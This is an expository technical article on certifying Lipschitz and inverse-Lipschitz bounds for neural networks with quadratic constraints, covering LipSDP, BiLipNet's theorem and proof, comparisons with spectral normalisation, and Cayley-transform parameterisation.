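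The method comes from control theory, where engineers must prove that a feedback system is stable even when one component is nonlinear or partly unknown. They replace that component with inequalities that relate its input and output signals. Anything they prove from the inequalities also holds for the real component. In 1997, Megretski and Rantzer set out a general framework of this kind using integral quadratic constraints, where the inequality applies to a total over time.

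Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which computes an upper bound on a trained network's Lipschitz constant by solving the semidefinite program above for any number of layers. LipSDP stacks the outputs of all hidden layers into one vector, so one matrix describes the whole network. Each layer's activation inequality involves only that layer and the one before it, so the matrix's only nonzero blocks are on or next to the diagonal. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes LipSDP as the least conservative upper bound with a polynomial-time guarantee.

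### The correction to LipSDP

The most accurate version of LipSDP in the 2019 paper was wrong. Besides a weight for each neuron, it allowed weights that couple pairs of neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues reasoned that, because all neurons apply the same function, the slope restriction should also give an inequality between two neurons:

((Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δz₁ − Δz₂))(Δz₁ − Δz₂) ≥ 0.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) disproved this with a counterexample in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*. When the inputs of two ReLUs change from (−1.5, 0) to (0, 1), Δv = (1.5, 1) and Δz = (0, 1), so the product is 1.5 × (−1) = −1.5. The expression in their paper is twice this product, so it should equal −3. They print −2, but the counterexample only requires a negative value.

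The slope restriction relates two points on the graph of the activation function. In a single run, (v₁, z₁) and (v₂, z₂) are two such points, so coupling the neurons is valid. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) lists such coupled constraints among those that a layer of ReLUs satisfies in any single run. But Δv₁ − Δv₂ combines four points, two from each run, so the slope restriction does not apply to it.

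Pauli and colleagues showed that the error can produce false certificates, using the cosine-like network above, written with different signs. Both of its neurons have the same Δv, so the false inequality reduces to −(Δz₁ − Δz₂)² ≥ 0, or −Δy² ≥ 0, which would mean that the output never changes. LipSDP with the coupled multiplier therefore accepts any positive ν, however small, although the network's slope reaches about 0.93.

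Restricting LipSDP to diagonal multipliers fixes the error, which did not affect its two less accurate versions. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the version with all the coupling weights gave bounds almost equal to a simple lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. This does not show that the method is tight, because an invalid bound can fall below the true constant. Despite the correction, the 2026 review by Luo and colleagues still takes its set of multipliers from the original lemma.

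Some ways of coupling neurons are valid for differences between runs. Vahedi Noori and colleagues characterised every incremental quadratic constraint that a layer of ReLUs satisfies. On a simple network, which they call an academic example, the full set gave a tighter Lipschitz bound than diagonal multipliers. The full set is hard to compute with because it requires checking that certain matrices are copositive, meaning that their quadratic expressions are zero or positive for every vector with no negative entries.

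### Other properties as targets

A Lipschitz bound is only one of the properties that can serve as the target inequality. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, stated the method for any inequality that is quadratic in Δx and Δy. The properties relevant to invertible networks all have this form:

| Property | Target inequality |
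|---|---|
| Lipschitz with bound ν | ν²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ 0 |
| Inverse-Lipschitz with bound μ | ‖Δy‖² − μ²‖Δx‖² ≥ 0 |
| μ-strongly monotone | ⟨Δx, Δy⟩ − μ‖Δx‖² ≥ 0 |
| One-sided Lipschitz with constant L | L‖Δx‖² − ⟨Δx, Δy⟩ ≥ 0 |

The last property limits only how far the output moves in the direction of the input change, and leaves sideways movement free.

Hashemi and colleagues also restricted the proof to a region of inputs. Their program first computes an interval that contains each neuron's input throughout the region, and then uses the range of slopes on that interval. If the slopes lie between α and β, the activation inequality becomes

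(Δz − αΔv)(βΔv − Δz) ≥ 0.

A narrower range of slopes gives a stronger inequality. For example, if a ReLU stays active throughout the region, its slope is exactly 1, so Δz = Δv. For a handwritten-digit classifier with three hidden layers, the Lipschitz bound was 6.75 on a small region of inputs and 14.38 globally. The smaller bound applies only when both inputs are in that region.

In their abstract, they list invertibility and one-sided Lipschitz bounds among the properties the method can capture, but their experiments cover only local Lipschitz bounds and the stability of a control system. Certifying a positive μ is harder than certifying ν. In an ordinary feed-forward network, the inputs affect the outputs only through the activations. Slopes in [0, 1] allow every activation to be flat between two different inputs. Then Δz = 0 satisfies all the activation inequalities and gives Δy = 0,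 so these inequalities cannot certify a positive μ.

There are two ways around this obstacle. One is to restrict the inputs to a bounded region, where an activation such as tanh has slopes above some positive α. The inequality with α and β then implies that Δz = 0 only if Δv = 0, which can give a local μ if the weight matrices also preserve enough of the difference. The other is to add a path from input to output that bypasses the activations, as a residual layer does, which can give a global μ.

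### The theorem behind BiLipNet

Wang and colleagues took the second route. Each nonlinear layer of their BiLipNet computes

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b),  y = μx + Yz + b_y,

where σ applies an activation function with slopes in [0, 1] to each entry. The vector z stacks the outputs of several hidden layers. Although z appears on both sides of the first equation, computing it requires no iteration, because W only passes values from each hidden layer to the next. The matrix U sends the input x to every hidden layer, and Y sends every hidden layer's output to y. The term μx is the path that bypasses the activations.

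Let γ = ν − μ, with ν > μ > 0. Their Theorem 3.2 states that the layer is μ-strongly monotone and ν-Lipschitz if some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries satisfies

Y = UᵀΛ  and  2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ ⪰ (2/γ)YᵀY.

The inequality A ⪰ B means that A − B has no negative eigenvalue. Equivalently, ΔzᵀAΔz ≥ ΔzᵀBΔz for every vector Δz.

Under the first condition, each neuron changes the output in the same direction that it responds to in the input. If uᵢ is the row of U for neuron i, the neuron responds to the component of x along uᵢ and adds λᵢuᵢ times its activation to the output. The second condition limits the size of these contributions and how strongly one hidden layer can affect the next.

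### The proof, line by line

Write the layer as μx + H(x), where H(x) = Yz + b_y, and let Δh = YΔz be the difference between two values of H. It is enough to prove two facts about H:

- H is monotone, meaning that ⟨Δx, Δh⟩ ≥ 0. Since Δy = μΔx + Δh, this gives ⟨Δx, Δy⟩ ≥ μ‖Δx‖².
- H has the Lipschitz bound γ. The triangle inequality then gives ‖Δy‖ ≤ (μ + γ)‖Δx‖ = ν‖Δx‖.

To prove that H is monotone, subtract the weighted activation term from ⟨Δx, Δh⟩ and substitute Δv = WΔz + UΔx:

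⟨Δx, Δh⟩ − ⟨Δv − Δz, ΛΔz⟩ = ⟨Δx, YΔz⟩ − ⟨UΔx, ΛΔz⟩ + ⟨(I − W)Δz, ΛΔz⟩.

The first two terms on the right combine into ⟨Δx, (Y − UᵀΛ)Δz⟩, which is zero by the first condition. The last term equals half of Δzᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)Δz, because a matrix and its transpose give the same quadratic expression. By the second condition, it is therefore at least half of (2/γ)‖YΔz‖², so

⟨Δx, Δh⟩ − ⟨Δv − Δz, ΛΔz⟩ ≥ (1/γ)‖YΔz‖² = (1/γ)‖Δh‖².

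The published proof has ‖YΔz‖² here, without the factor 1/γ, and that inequality can fail when γ is greater than 1. For example, for a single neuron with λu² = γ, the left side equals λΔz², whereas ‖YΔz‖² equals γλΔz². This error does not affect the theorem, because monotonicity only requires the right side to be at least zero.

With the factor restored, the inequality proves more than monotonicity. The activation term is never negative, so

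⟨Δx, Δh⟩ ≥ (1/γ)‖Δh‖².

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the left side by ‖Δx‖‖Δh‖. When ‖Δh‖ is not zero, dividing by it gives the Lipschitz bound for H, ‖Δh‖ ≤ γ‖Δx‖. A single inequality therefore proves both facts.

Wang and colleagues prove the Lipschitz bound separately. They start from γ‖Δx‖² − (1/γ)‖Δh‖², subtract twice the activation term and substitute for Δv as before. By the first condition, the result is

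γ‖Δx‖² − 2⟨Δx, Δh⟩ − (1/γ)‖Δh‖² + Δzᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)Δz.

The second condition makes the last term at least (2/γ)‖Δh‖². The whole expression is therefore at least

γ‖Δx‖² − 2⟨Δx, Δh⟩ + (1/γ)‖Δh‖² = ‖√γ Δx − Δh/√γ‖² ≥ 0.

Adding back the activation term shows that γ²‖Δx‖² ≥ ‖Δh‖². The constants in this part are correct. The published version ends with a strict inequality, but it should be ≥ because both sides are zero when the two inputs are equal.

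### What the certified layers have in common

The inequality ⟨Δx, Δh⟩ ≥ (1/γ)‖Δh‖² also restricts the layer more than its two bounds do. Completing the square turns it into ‖Δh − (γ/2)Δx‖ ≤ (γ/2)‖Δx‖, and adding μΔx to Δh gives

‖Δy − ((ν + μ)/2)Δx‖ ≤ ((ν − μ)/2)‖Δx‖.

So Δy lies in a ball centred on a multiple of Δx. This ball is smaller than the half-moon-shaped region that strong monotonicity and a Lipschitz bound allow. At a distortion of 8, the largest possible angle between Δx and Δy falls from 83 degrees to 51, which the matrix A from the earlier worked example reaches.

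Dividing the layer by (ν + μ)/2 gives a map x + g(x), where g has a Lipschitz bound of (ν − μ)/(ν + μ), which is below 1. For μ = 0.5 and ν = 4, this bound is about 0.78. Apart from a scale factor, every layer that the theorem certifies is therefore an i-ResNet layer in the mathematical sense. Since the theorem does not cover a wider class of maps, any advantage over spectral normalisation must come from proving a better bound for g.

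### Two small layers

With one neuron and a one-dimensional input, the theorem gives exact bounds for ReLU. If U = u, W = 0 and Y = uλ, the second condition reduces to λu² ≤ γ. With u = 1, λ = 3.5 and μ = 0.5, the layer is y = 0.5x + 3.5 max(0, x), apart from biases. Its slope is 0.5 for negative x and 4 for positive x, which match the certified bounds μ = 0.5 and ν = 4.

With two hidden layers, the upper bound can be loose. Let z₁ = max(0, x), z₂ = max(0, x + z₁) and y = x + z₁ + z₂. All the nonzero entries of U, W and Y are 1, so Y = UᵀΛ forces λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. The second condition then requires that the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), minus 2/γ times the matrix of ones, have no negative eigenvalue. Along the direction (1, 1), this means 1 − 4/γ ≥ 0, so γ ≥ 4. The certified bounds are μ = 1 and ν = 5, but the true slopes are 1 and 4.

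The looseness comes from using the same multiplier for both properties. The monotonicity target has no ‖Δx‖² term to offset a mixed term in Δx and Δz, so the mixed term must be zero, which fixes Λ. In a separate proof of the Lipschitz bound for H, Λ can be chosen freely. In this example, LipSDP with λ₁ = 6 and λ₂ = 1.5 certifies a bound of exactly 3 for H, and therefore ν = 4 for the layer. After training, one can apply LipSDP to H to look for a lower ν than the theorem gives, while keeping the theorem's μ.

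### Which activation functions qualify

The theorem covers any activation function that acts on each neuron separately and has slopes in [0, 1]. Wang and colleagues list ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, arctan and softplus. The sigmoid's slopes never exceed 1/4, so the range [0, 1] is valid but wider than necessary, and rescaling the function allows a tighter bound. Functions whose slopes exceed 1 need rescaling before the theorem applies.

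The LipSwish activation of Residual Flows does not qualify, because its slope is slightly negative for some inputs. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) gives incremental quadratic constraints for slopes in any interval [k₁, k₂], again with diagonal multipliers. But the proof of Theorem 3.2 uses the constraint for slopes in [0, 1], so a layer with LipSwish would need a modified condition.

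GroupSort is a harder case because it sorts values within groups of neurons instead of acting on each neuron separately. MaxMin, the version with groups of two, outputs the larger value and then the smaller one. These functions are popular in networks designed for a small ν because they preserve the length of gradients, but they violate the activation inequality. For example, MaxMin sends (0, 2) to (2, 0) and leaves (1, 0) unchanged, so Δv = (−1, 2) and Δz = (1, 0). For the first neuron, (Δv₁ − Δz₁)Δz₁ = −2.

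*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) shows that rewriting MaxMin as a small residual network of ReLUs and applying LipSDP gives a Lipschitz bound of √2, although MaxMin's Lipschitz constant is 1. The paper therefore derives new constraints from two properties of sorting: it never increases the distance between two vectors, and it leaves the sum of each group unchanged. The first property gives an inequality for each group, ‖Δv‖² − ‖Δz‖² ≥ 0, which can be multiplied by any nonnegative weight in a proof. The second gives an equation, whose weight can be positive or negative. The paper also derives similar constraints for the Householder activation, which either leaves a group of values unchanged or reflects it, depending on which side of a plane it lies.

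These constraints give upper bounds for networks with sorting activations. They do not directly extend Theorem 3.2, because its proof requires ⟨Δv − Δz, ΛΔz⟩ ≥ 0 and sorting is not even monotone (in the MaxMin example, ⟨Δv, Δz⟩ = −1). But if they prove a Lipschitz bound c < 1 for a block g containing GroupSort, then the residual layer x + g(x) has the inverse-Lipschitz bound μ = 1 − c, as in an i-ResNet.

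## Why are these certificates tighter than spectral normalisation, and by how much?

Multiplying spectral norms gives a loose bound for two reasons. First, like any product of layer bounds, it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most. Second, it allows activation slopes between −1 and 1 even when the actual slopes lie between 0 and 1, so neurons that partly cancel each other count as if they added up. Incremental quadratic constraints reduce both sources of looseness, because one matrix inequality can cover several layers at once and the activation inequality excludes negative slopes. A third source remains because the constraints let each neuron's slope vary independently of the others.

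LipSDP is never looser than the product of norms. For each neuron,

Δv² − Δz² = (Δv − Δz)² + 2(Δv − Δz)Δz,

so the activation inequality implies |Δz| ≤ |Δv|, which is all the product bound uses about the activation. The proof by norms is therefore one of the proofs that the semidefinite program searches through. How much the best proof improves on it depends on the network.

### Three ReLU networks

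| Network H, where σ is ReLU | Product of norms | Quadratic bound | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x + a) − σ(x + b), with a ≠ b | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| UᵀΛσ(Ux), with U = diag(1, 10) and Λ = diag(1, 0.01) | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| σ(x) − σ(−x) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first network has the same form as the cosine-like tanh network in the previous section, so the same identity, which uses only the range of the slopes, proves a bound of 1. The input weights (1, 1) and output weights (1, −1) each have norm √2, so the product of norms is 2. That bound would be tight if one neuron could have slope 1 while the other had slope −1.

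For the residual layer x + 0.75H(x), the product bound on the second term is 1.5, so spectral normalisation cannot certify that the layer is invertible. The quadratic bound is 0.75, which gives μ = 0.25 and ν = 1.75. If a < b, H has slope −1 between its two kinks, so the layer's smallest slope is exactly 0.25. Theorem 3.2, the result behind BiLipNet, does not apply to the layer as written, because the second neuron's contribution to the output decreases as its input increases. However, replacing that neuron's −σ(v) with the equivalent −v − σ(−v) puts the layer in the required form, and the theorem then gives the same two bounds.

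*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar function, σ(3x) − σ(2x), to show how restricting the slopes of σ tightens the bound. If σ is the identity, the Lipschitz constant is 3 − 2 = 1. If the slopes of σ can be anywhere in [−1, 1], the best bound that holds for every such σ is 3 + 2 = 5. If the slopes are restricted to [0, 1], it is 3.

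In the second network, U stretches the second coordinate by 10 and UᵀΛ = diag(1, 0.1) shrinks it by the same factor. The product bound multiplies the 10 from the second coordinate by the 1 from the first. Since W = 0, the second condition of Theorem 3.2 becomes Λ ⪰ (1/γ)diag(1, 0.01), which holds for γ = 1. The theorem therefore certifies x + H(x) as (1, 2)-Lipschitz. These bounds are exact because H applies ReLU to each coordinate, which gives the layer slopes of 1 and 2.

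Rescaling the neurons would also reduce the product bound for this H to 1. Because ReLU satisfies σ(10v) = 10σ(v), dividing the second neuron's input weight by 10 and multiplying its output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged. The i-ResNet formula would still give μ = 1 − 1 = 0 for x + H(x). Getting μ = 1 requires knowing that H is monotone, which a norm cannot establish because it does not depend on sign. Rescaling does not help with the first network, where the product is at least 2 for any scaling.

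The third network is the identity, since max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. Exactly one of its neurons is active at any nonzero input, but the activation inequalities allow both slopes to be 1 at once. The output would then change twice as fast as the input, so no proof based on these inequalities alone can give a bound below 2.

Biases cause a similar problem. If a = b in the first network, H is zero everywhere, but the quadratic bound is still 1 because it uses differences in which the biases cancel. Kuang and colleagues prove that this gap can grow with width. For both ReLU and tanh, they construct networks with d hidden neurons whose product bound grows in proportion to d. Changing only the biases moves the true constant between zero and a value that also grows in proportion to d. A certificate that ignores biases must be at least as large as the largest of these constants.

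### The same functions, with a better proof

As the previous section showed, every layer F that Theorem 3.2 certifies is an i-ResNet layer apart from a scale factor. A formula for F follows, although Wang and colleagues do not state it:

F(x) = ((μ + ν)/2)x + ((ν − μ)/2)N(x),

where N has a Lipschitz bound of 1. Conversely, by the bounds for i-ResNet layers, any such N makes F μ-strongly monotone and ν-Lipschitz. Spectral normalisation and Theorem 3.2 differ in which maps N they can certify.

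The one-neuron layer 0.5x + 3.5 max(0, x) from the previous section shows the difference. It equals 2.25x + 1.75|x|, so N(x) = |x|. Dividing by 2.25 turns it into the residual layer x + 0.78|x|. Writing the second term as a ReLU network takes two neurons, 0.78(σ(x) + σ(−x)), and the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms is then 1.56. Spectral normalisation would shrink the weights until this product fell below 1, which would change the function. LipSDP gives a Lipschitz bound of 0.78 for the same two neurons, because their contributions to the slope have opposite signs.

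This generalises to every residual block with one input, one output and one hidden layer of ReLUs. Let g(x) be the sum of vᵢσ(wᵢx + bᵢ) over the neurons. Between any two points, neuron i changes the slope of g by at most |vᵢwᵢ|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these changes add up to at most ‖v‖‖w‖, which is the product bound and therefore at most c. The certificate allows slopes anywhere from −c to c, a range of width 2c, but the slopes of any single g span at most c. The steepest slope of x + g(x) is therefore at most 1/(1 − c) times the flattest, while the certified distortion is (1 + c)/(1 − c). At c = 0.98, the certified distortion is 99, but the layer's actual distortion is at most 50.

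Neither method can certify every strongly monotone and Lipschitz map. For example, a rotation of the plane by 60 degrees is strongly monotone with μ = 0.5 and Lipschitz with ν = 1, but its output difference is 0.90‖Δx‖ away from 0.75Δx, and the formula for F allows at most 0.25‖Δx‖. BiLipNet gets its rotations from the orthogonal layers between the certified ones.

### Fitting a step function

Wang and colleagues tested how much of a certified range each architecture can use. They trained networks with certified bounds (0.1, 10) to fit a function that jumps from −2 to 2 at zero, using 1,000 random points between −2 and 2. No network with a finite ν can reproduce the jump. The least-squares fit within these bounds, calculated by hand, has slope 10 between about −0.19 and 0.19, and slope 0.1 on either side. A network that comes close to this fit uses nearly the whole certified range, so its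 certificate must be nearly tight.

The BiLipNet model was a single residual layer with 8 hidden layers of 32 neurons, about 15,800 parameters. The experiment compared it with i-ResNets and i-DenseNets of similar size, at depths from 2 to 8, and measured each trained network's slopes by finite differences. BiLipNet came much closer to the optimum than the spectrally normalised networks, whose measured slopes stayed well inside their certified bounds.

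The limit derived above suggests why extra depth did not solve the i-ResNets' problem. If a stack of one-hidden-layer blocks has a certified distortion of 100, with each block contributing an equal factor, its ratio of steepest to flattest slope can reach at most 50.5 with one block, 30 with two and 14 with eight. These figures are not exact for the i-ResNets in the experiment, whose blocks had two hidden layers, but splitting a fixed distortion among more blocks leaves part of it unused in each block.

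The result for a harder regression problem was similar. The target was a 20-dimensional version of the Rosenbrock function, which has a long curved valley and is a standard test for optimisers. Each model computed a constant plus half the squared length of a bi-Lipschitz network's output. Trained on 10,000 points, BiLipNet reached almost zero training error at a moderate distortion. The i-ResNet and i-DenseNet did not reach a small training error at any distortion Wang and colleagues tried. The experiment does not show whether these models could not represent the function under their constraints or the optimiser could not find the right weights.

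### Image classification at equal bounds

For images, Wang and colleagues started from SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process of Liu and colleagues (2020). SNGP passes an image through residual layers and then a Gaussian process, which is meant to give high uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. This works only if the layers keep distant inputs apart. The original SNGP allowed each weight matrix a norm of up to 6, so it guaranteed no positive μ. Wang and colleagues set the limit c below 1 and removed batch normalisation, which can undo the constraint.

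The network has three bi-Lipschitz components of four residual layers each. In the rival model, a BiLipNet with the same certified bounds replaced each component. Both models had about 14 million parameters. These are the average accuracies on clean test images over five training runs:

| c | CIFAR-10, SNGP | CIFAR-10, BiLipNet | CIFAR-100, SNGP | CIFAR-100, BiLipNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 76.7% | 86.2% | 36.9% | 51.0% |
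| 0.65 | 72.5% | 86.7% | 33.0% | 55.2% |
| 0.35 | 62.7% | 84.5% | 26.5% | 54.4% |

The accuracy gap between BiLipNet and SNGP is widest at c = 0.35, where each component has a certified distortion of 18.6. BiLipNet at that setting is also more accurate than SNGP at c = 0.95, where the distortion certified for each component is 2.3 million. SNGP's accuracy keeps rising with c, while BiLipNet's peaks at 0.65. We would expect this if SNGP can use only a small part of its certified range and so needs a much larger one. On artificially corrupted images, BiLipNet leads by 12 to 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 10 to 22 on CIFAR-100.

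BiLipNet was better calibrated than SNGP on clean CIFAR-10 images but worse on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, its expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, was 0.010 at c = 0.35, against 0.069 for SNGP. On CIFAR-100, the error was 0.194 for BiLipNet and 0.101 for SNGP. Wang and colleagues describe BiLipNet's error there as slightly higher, but it is nearly double SNGP's at two of the three settings. BiLipNet still had the better negative log-likelihood, a score that reflects both accuracy and calibration (1.88 against 3.02, lower being better). The worse calibration matters because the model's purpose is to report uncertainty, and a tighter certificate does not correct it.

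Part of the accuracy gap comes from removing batch normalisation, which makes a network designed around it harder to train, rather than from the proofs. With batch normalisation restored, SNGP reached 61.9% on CIFAR-100 at a nominal c of 0.35 and 72.3% at 0.95, well above BiLipNet at both settings, but without any certificate. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that, of these two designs with the same guaranteed μ and ν, the one certified by quadratic constraints classified images much better.

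A small test on two-dimensional data supports the same conclusion. The training points formed two interlocking crescents, and a separate cluster represented unfamiliar data. With a certified distortion of about 1.8, SNGP failed to separate the cluster completely from the training data, but BiLipNet succeeded. BiLipNet's uncertainty map resembled that of an SNGP with a certified distortion of about 6,900.

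### Two certificates for one network

Comparing trained networks mixes the quality of the proof with the effects of architecture and training. Applying two methods to the same weights isolates the proof. Kuang and colleagues did this for a three-layer ReLU network with 100 neurons per layer, trained on MNIST:

| Method | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 26.78 | not reported |
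| Product after rescaling the neurons | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

ECLipsE splits LipSDP's large matrix inequality into a sequence of smaller ones, one for each layer, and lowered the bound by a third. Rescaling searches for the positive factor by which to multiply each neuron's output weights and divide its input weights, as in the second of the three examples, to minimise the product of norms. Rescaling alone achieved more than half of ECLipsE's reduction in about a tenth of the time. Kuang and colleagues add that the remaining gap almost vanishes in some other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser.

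Kuang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the product bound was too high by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. The largest factor comes from a 100-layer network with random weights in the original LipSDP paper by Fazlyab and colleagues. The directions that random matrices stretch most rarely line up from one layer to the next, so the product bound's error grows with each layer. How much a better certificate improves on the product bound therefore depends on the network's depth and on how the weights were obtained.

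Fazlyab and colleagues also compared the valid version of LipSDP with two other methods on MNIST networks with five hidden layers and over 97% test accuracy. CPLip, by Combettes and Pesquet, has a running time that grows exponentially with depth. SeqLip, by Scaman and Virmaux, relies on a greedy search and can underestimate the Lipschitz constant. LipSDP gave smaller values than both. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that their bounds nearly equalled the true constants, judging by the norm of the product of all the weight matrices.

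The norm of the matrix product is not always a lower bound on the true constant. It equals the network's stretching factor when every activation has slope 1, which may not happen for any input. In an example from Kuang and colleagues, y = σ(1000x) feeds into z = σ(−1000y). The product of the weights has magnitude one million, but y is never negative, so z is always zero and the true constant is 0. LipSDP cannot certify a bound below one million here, because its activation inequalities allow both slopes to be 1. A LipSDP bound close to the norm of the matrix product is thus nearly the best that any proof treating the slopes as independent can achieve, but it may still be far above the true constant.

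*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) computes exact Lipschitz constants for small ReLU networks, which gives some idea of how far the certified bounds still are from the true values. It begins with an upper bound that allows every undecided neuron any slope from 0 to 1. It then splits the inputs by whether a chosen neuron is active, discards any combination of active and inactive neurons that no input can produce, and repeats. On σ(x) − σ(−x), one split at zero gives the correct constant of 1.

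For a network with two hidden layers of 5 neurons, the first bound was 8.81 and the exact constant 6.77 on the chosen region of inputs. With three hidden layers of 30 neurons, the figures were 139.8 and 19.5, and the computation took 79 seconds instead of 0.2. Treating the slopes as independent explains only part of this sevenfold gap, because the first bound also loses information by applying interval arithmetic to each entry of the Jacobian separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so the exact approach does not extend to large networks. Restricting the region also helps, and takes less computation. The local constraints of Hashemi and colleagues make the bound depend on the biases again, because the biases determine which neurons can switch within the region.

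### Recent work on the product bound and on scale

Changing the network can also tighten the product bound. Kuang and colleagues replace each activation with the pair (cos x, sin x). The derivative of this pair, (−sin x, cos x), always has length 1, so no neuron is ever flat. The pair also makes biases unnecessary, because any sum of shifted sines of the same x equals A cos x + B sin x for some A and B. If two shifted sines cancel, A and B are both zero, and so is the product bound. LipSDP applied to the original sines would not account for the cancellation.

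They trained classifiers under a limit on this product and compared them with four established designs for Lipschitz-bounded networks, two of which use semidefinite constraints. Their classifiers had lower cross-entropy, the usual training loss, for most of the limits they tested. So a bound that is loose for ordinary ReLU networks is not necessarily loose for networks trained with a limit on it. The comparison covers only ν, and an inverse-Lipschitz bound would still need a residual path.

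*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) proposes two methods intended to make matrix inequalities practical for larger networks. Lip-Loop changes variables so that the LipSDP condition becomes jointly convex in the transformed weights and the multipliers. On MNIST, it produced a network with a reported Lipschitz bound of 9.8 and 97.1% accuracy, compared with 140.6 and 96.5% for ordinary training. RS-LMI, the version for larger networks, imposes a separate inequality on each layer and tests it only on a random low-dimensional subspace.

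RS-LMI loses the advantage of quadratic constraints because it uses a separate inequality for each layer. The best value for each inequality is the square of the layer's spectral norm, so multiplying the layers' results gives the product bound again. According to the paper's Theorem 5.1, the full LipSDP bound also equals this product, but the first of the three examples is a counterexample, with a LipSDP bound of 1 and a product of 2. On CIFAR-10, ul Abdeen and colleagues report a bound of 13.58 for RS-LMI and 35.45 for GloRo, an earlier method that multiplies spectral norms. Since both bounds are products over layers, the difference comes from the trained weights, not from a tighter proof method.

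Testing on a random subspace also weakens the certificate. Suppose a matrix stretches one direction in a 1,000-dimensional space by 10 and sends all perpendicular directions to zero. Within a random 10-dimensional subspace, its largest stretching factor is typically about 1, so the sketched inequality can hold with a bound ten times too low. The paper claims only that the bound holds with high probability, and even that claim fails for this matrix. A guarantee requires computing the full spectral norms of the trained weights.

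### Looseness across layers

Theorem 3.2 certifies a block of several hidden layers in one proof, but a BiLipNet contains several such blocks, and its overall bounds are the products of the blocks' bounds. In the image experiments, the three components together have a certified distortion of 18.6³, or about 6,400, at c = 0.35 and about 10¹⁹ at c = 0.95, before counting any layers between them.

Part of this loss comes from bounding each block separately. Suppose the first block maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + 3σ(x₁), x₂), and the second applies the same function to x₂ and leaves x₁ unchanged. The theorem certifies each block as (1, 4)-Lipschitz, which is exact, so the product rule gives ν = 16 for the pair. The true constant is 4, because no coordinate passes through both nonlinear functions. LipSDP certifies 4 when applied to both blocks at once.

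Another part of the looseness would remain even with a joint proof. Let F₁(x) = 0.5x + 3.5σ(x) and F₂(x) = 0.5x − 3.5σ(−x). F₁ has slope 4 for positive inputs and 0.5 for negative ones, and F₂ has the reverse. Since F₁ preserves the sign of its input, F₂(F₁(x)) = 2x, which has distortion 1. The product rule gives bounds of 0.25 and 16, a distortion of 64. A joint quadratic proof gives the same bounds because it allows both blocks to be steep at once or flat at once.

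A joint proof is possible for μ as well as ν. For a stack of residual blocks with fixed weights, one can take ‖Δy‖² − μ²‖Δx‖² ≥ 0 as the target and maximise μ² over all the multipliers, which is again a semidefinite program. The result is never worse than the product of the blocks' separate values from Theorem 3.2, because

‖Δy‖² − μ²‖Δx‖² = ‖Δy − μΔx‖² + 2μ(⟨Δx, Δy⟩ − μ‖Δx‖²)

turns each block's proof of strong monotonicity into a proof of this kind, and the program can combine them.

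Large networks are hard to bound this way because the matrix grows with the total number of neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues had the same problem with LipSDP, so they split deep networks into pieces, bounded each piece and multiplied the results. With five-layer pieces, they bounded a network of 50,000 hidden neurons in about 12 minutes. But multiplying the bounds again assumes, at every split, that the most-stretched output of one piece enters the next along the direction that piece stretches most.

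## How is a network built so that its bounds hold throughout training?

Theorem 3.2 certifies a layer whose weights satisfy a matrix inequality, but an ordinary training step can change the weights so that they no longer satisfy it. Solving a semidefinite program after every step would bring them back, but Wang and colleagues reject this because it generally does not scale. The matrix has one row for every hidden neuron, and training takes many steps. Their CIFAR networks needed about 39,000 steps (200 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 256). ECLipsE took nearly five minutes to bound one small MNIST network, and at that rate 39,000 solves would take about four months.

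The network is built with a direct parameterisation, a differentiable formula that turns any list of real numbers, called the free parameters, into weights that satisfy the condition for the certified bounds. The formula can produce every set of weights that satisfies this condition. For example, λ = eᵈ turns any real number d into a positive λ, and can produce every positive number. The optimiser changes only the free parameters, so training is unconstrained and the bounds hold at every step.

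For a layer with one input and one neuron, the theorem requires λu² ≤ γ, where u is the input weight, λ the multiplier and γ = ν − μ. Take two free parameters d and q, and compute

ψ = eᵈ,  Q = −2q/(1 + q²),  u = √(2γ) Q/ψ,  λ = ψ²/2.

Q lies between −1 and 1 for every q, and λu² = γQ², so the condition always holds. With ReLU, the layer's two slopes are μ and μ + γQ², which span the full certified range when Q = 1.

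### The Cayley transform

With many neurons, the number Q becomes a matrix that must not stretch any vector, and the construction also needs matrices with orthonormal columns. The Cayley transform produces these. It takes a square matrix G stacked on top of a matrix H with the same number of columns, computes Z = Gᵀ − G + HᵀH, and returns a matrix J with two blocks:

- top: (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z)
- bottom: −2H(I + Z)⁻¹.

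I + Z is always invertible because its symmetric part, I + HᵀH, has no eigenvalue below 1. Multiplying JᵀJ by (I + Z)ᵀ on the left and by I + Z on the right gives (I − Z)ᵀ(I − Z) + 4HᵀH. Since Z + Zᵀ = 2HᵀH, this equals (I + Z)ᵀ(I + Z), so JᵀJ = I and J has orthonormal columns.

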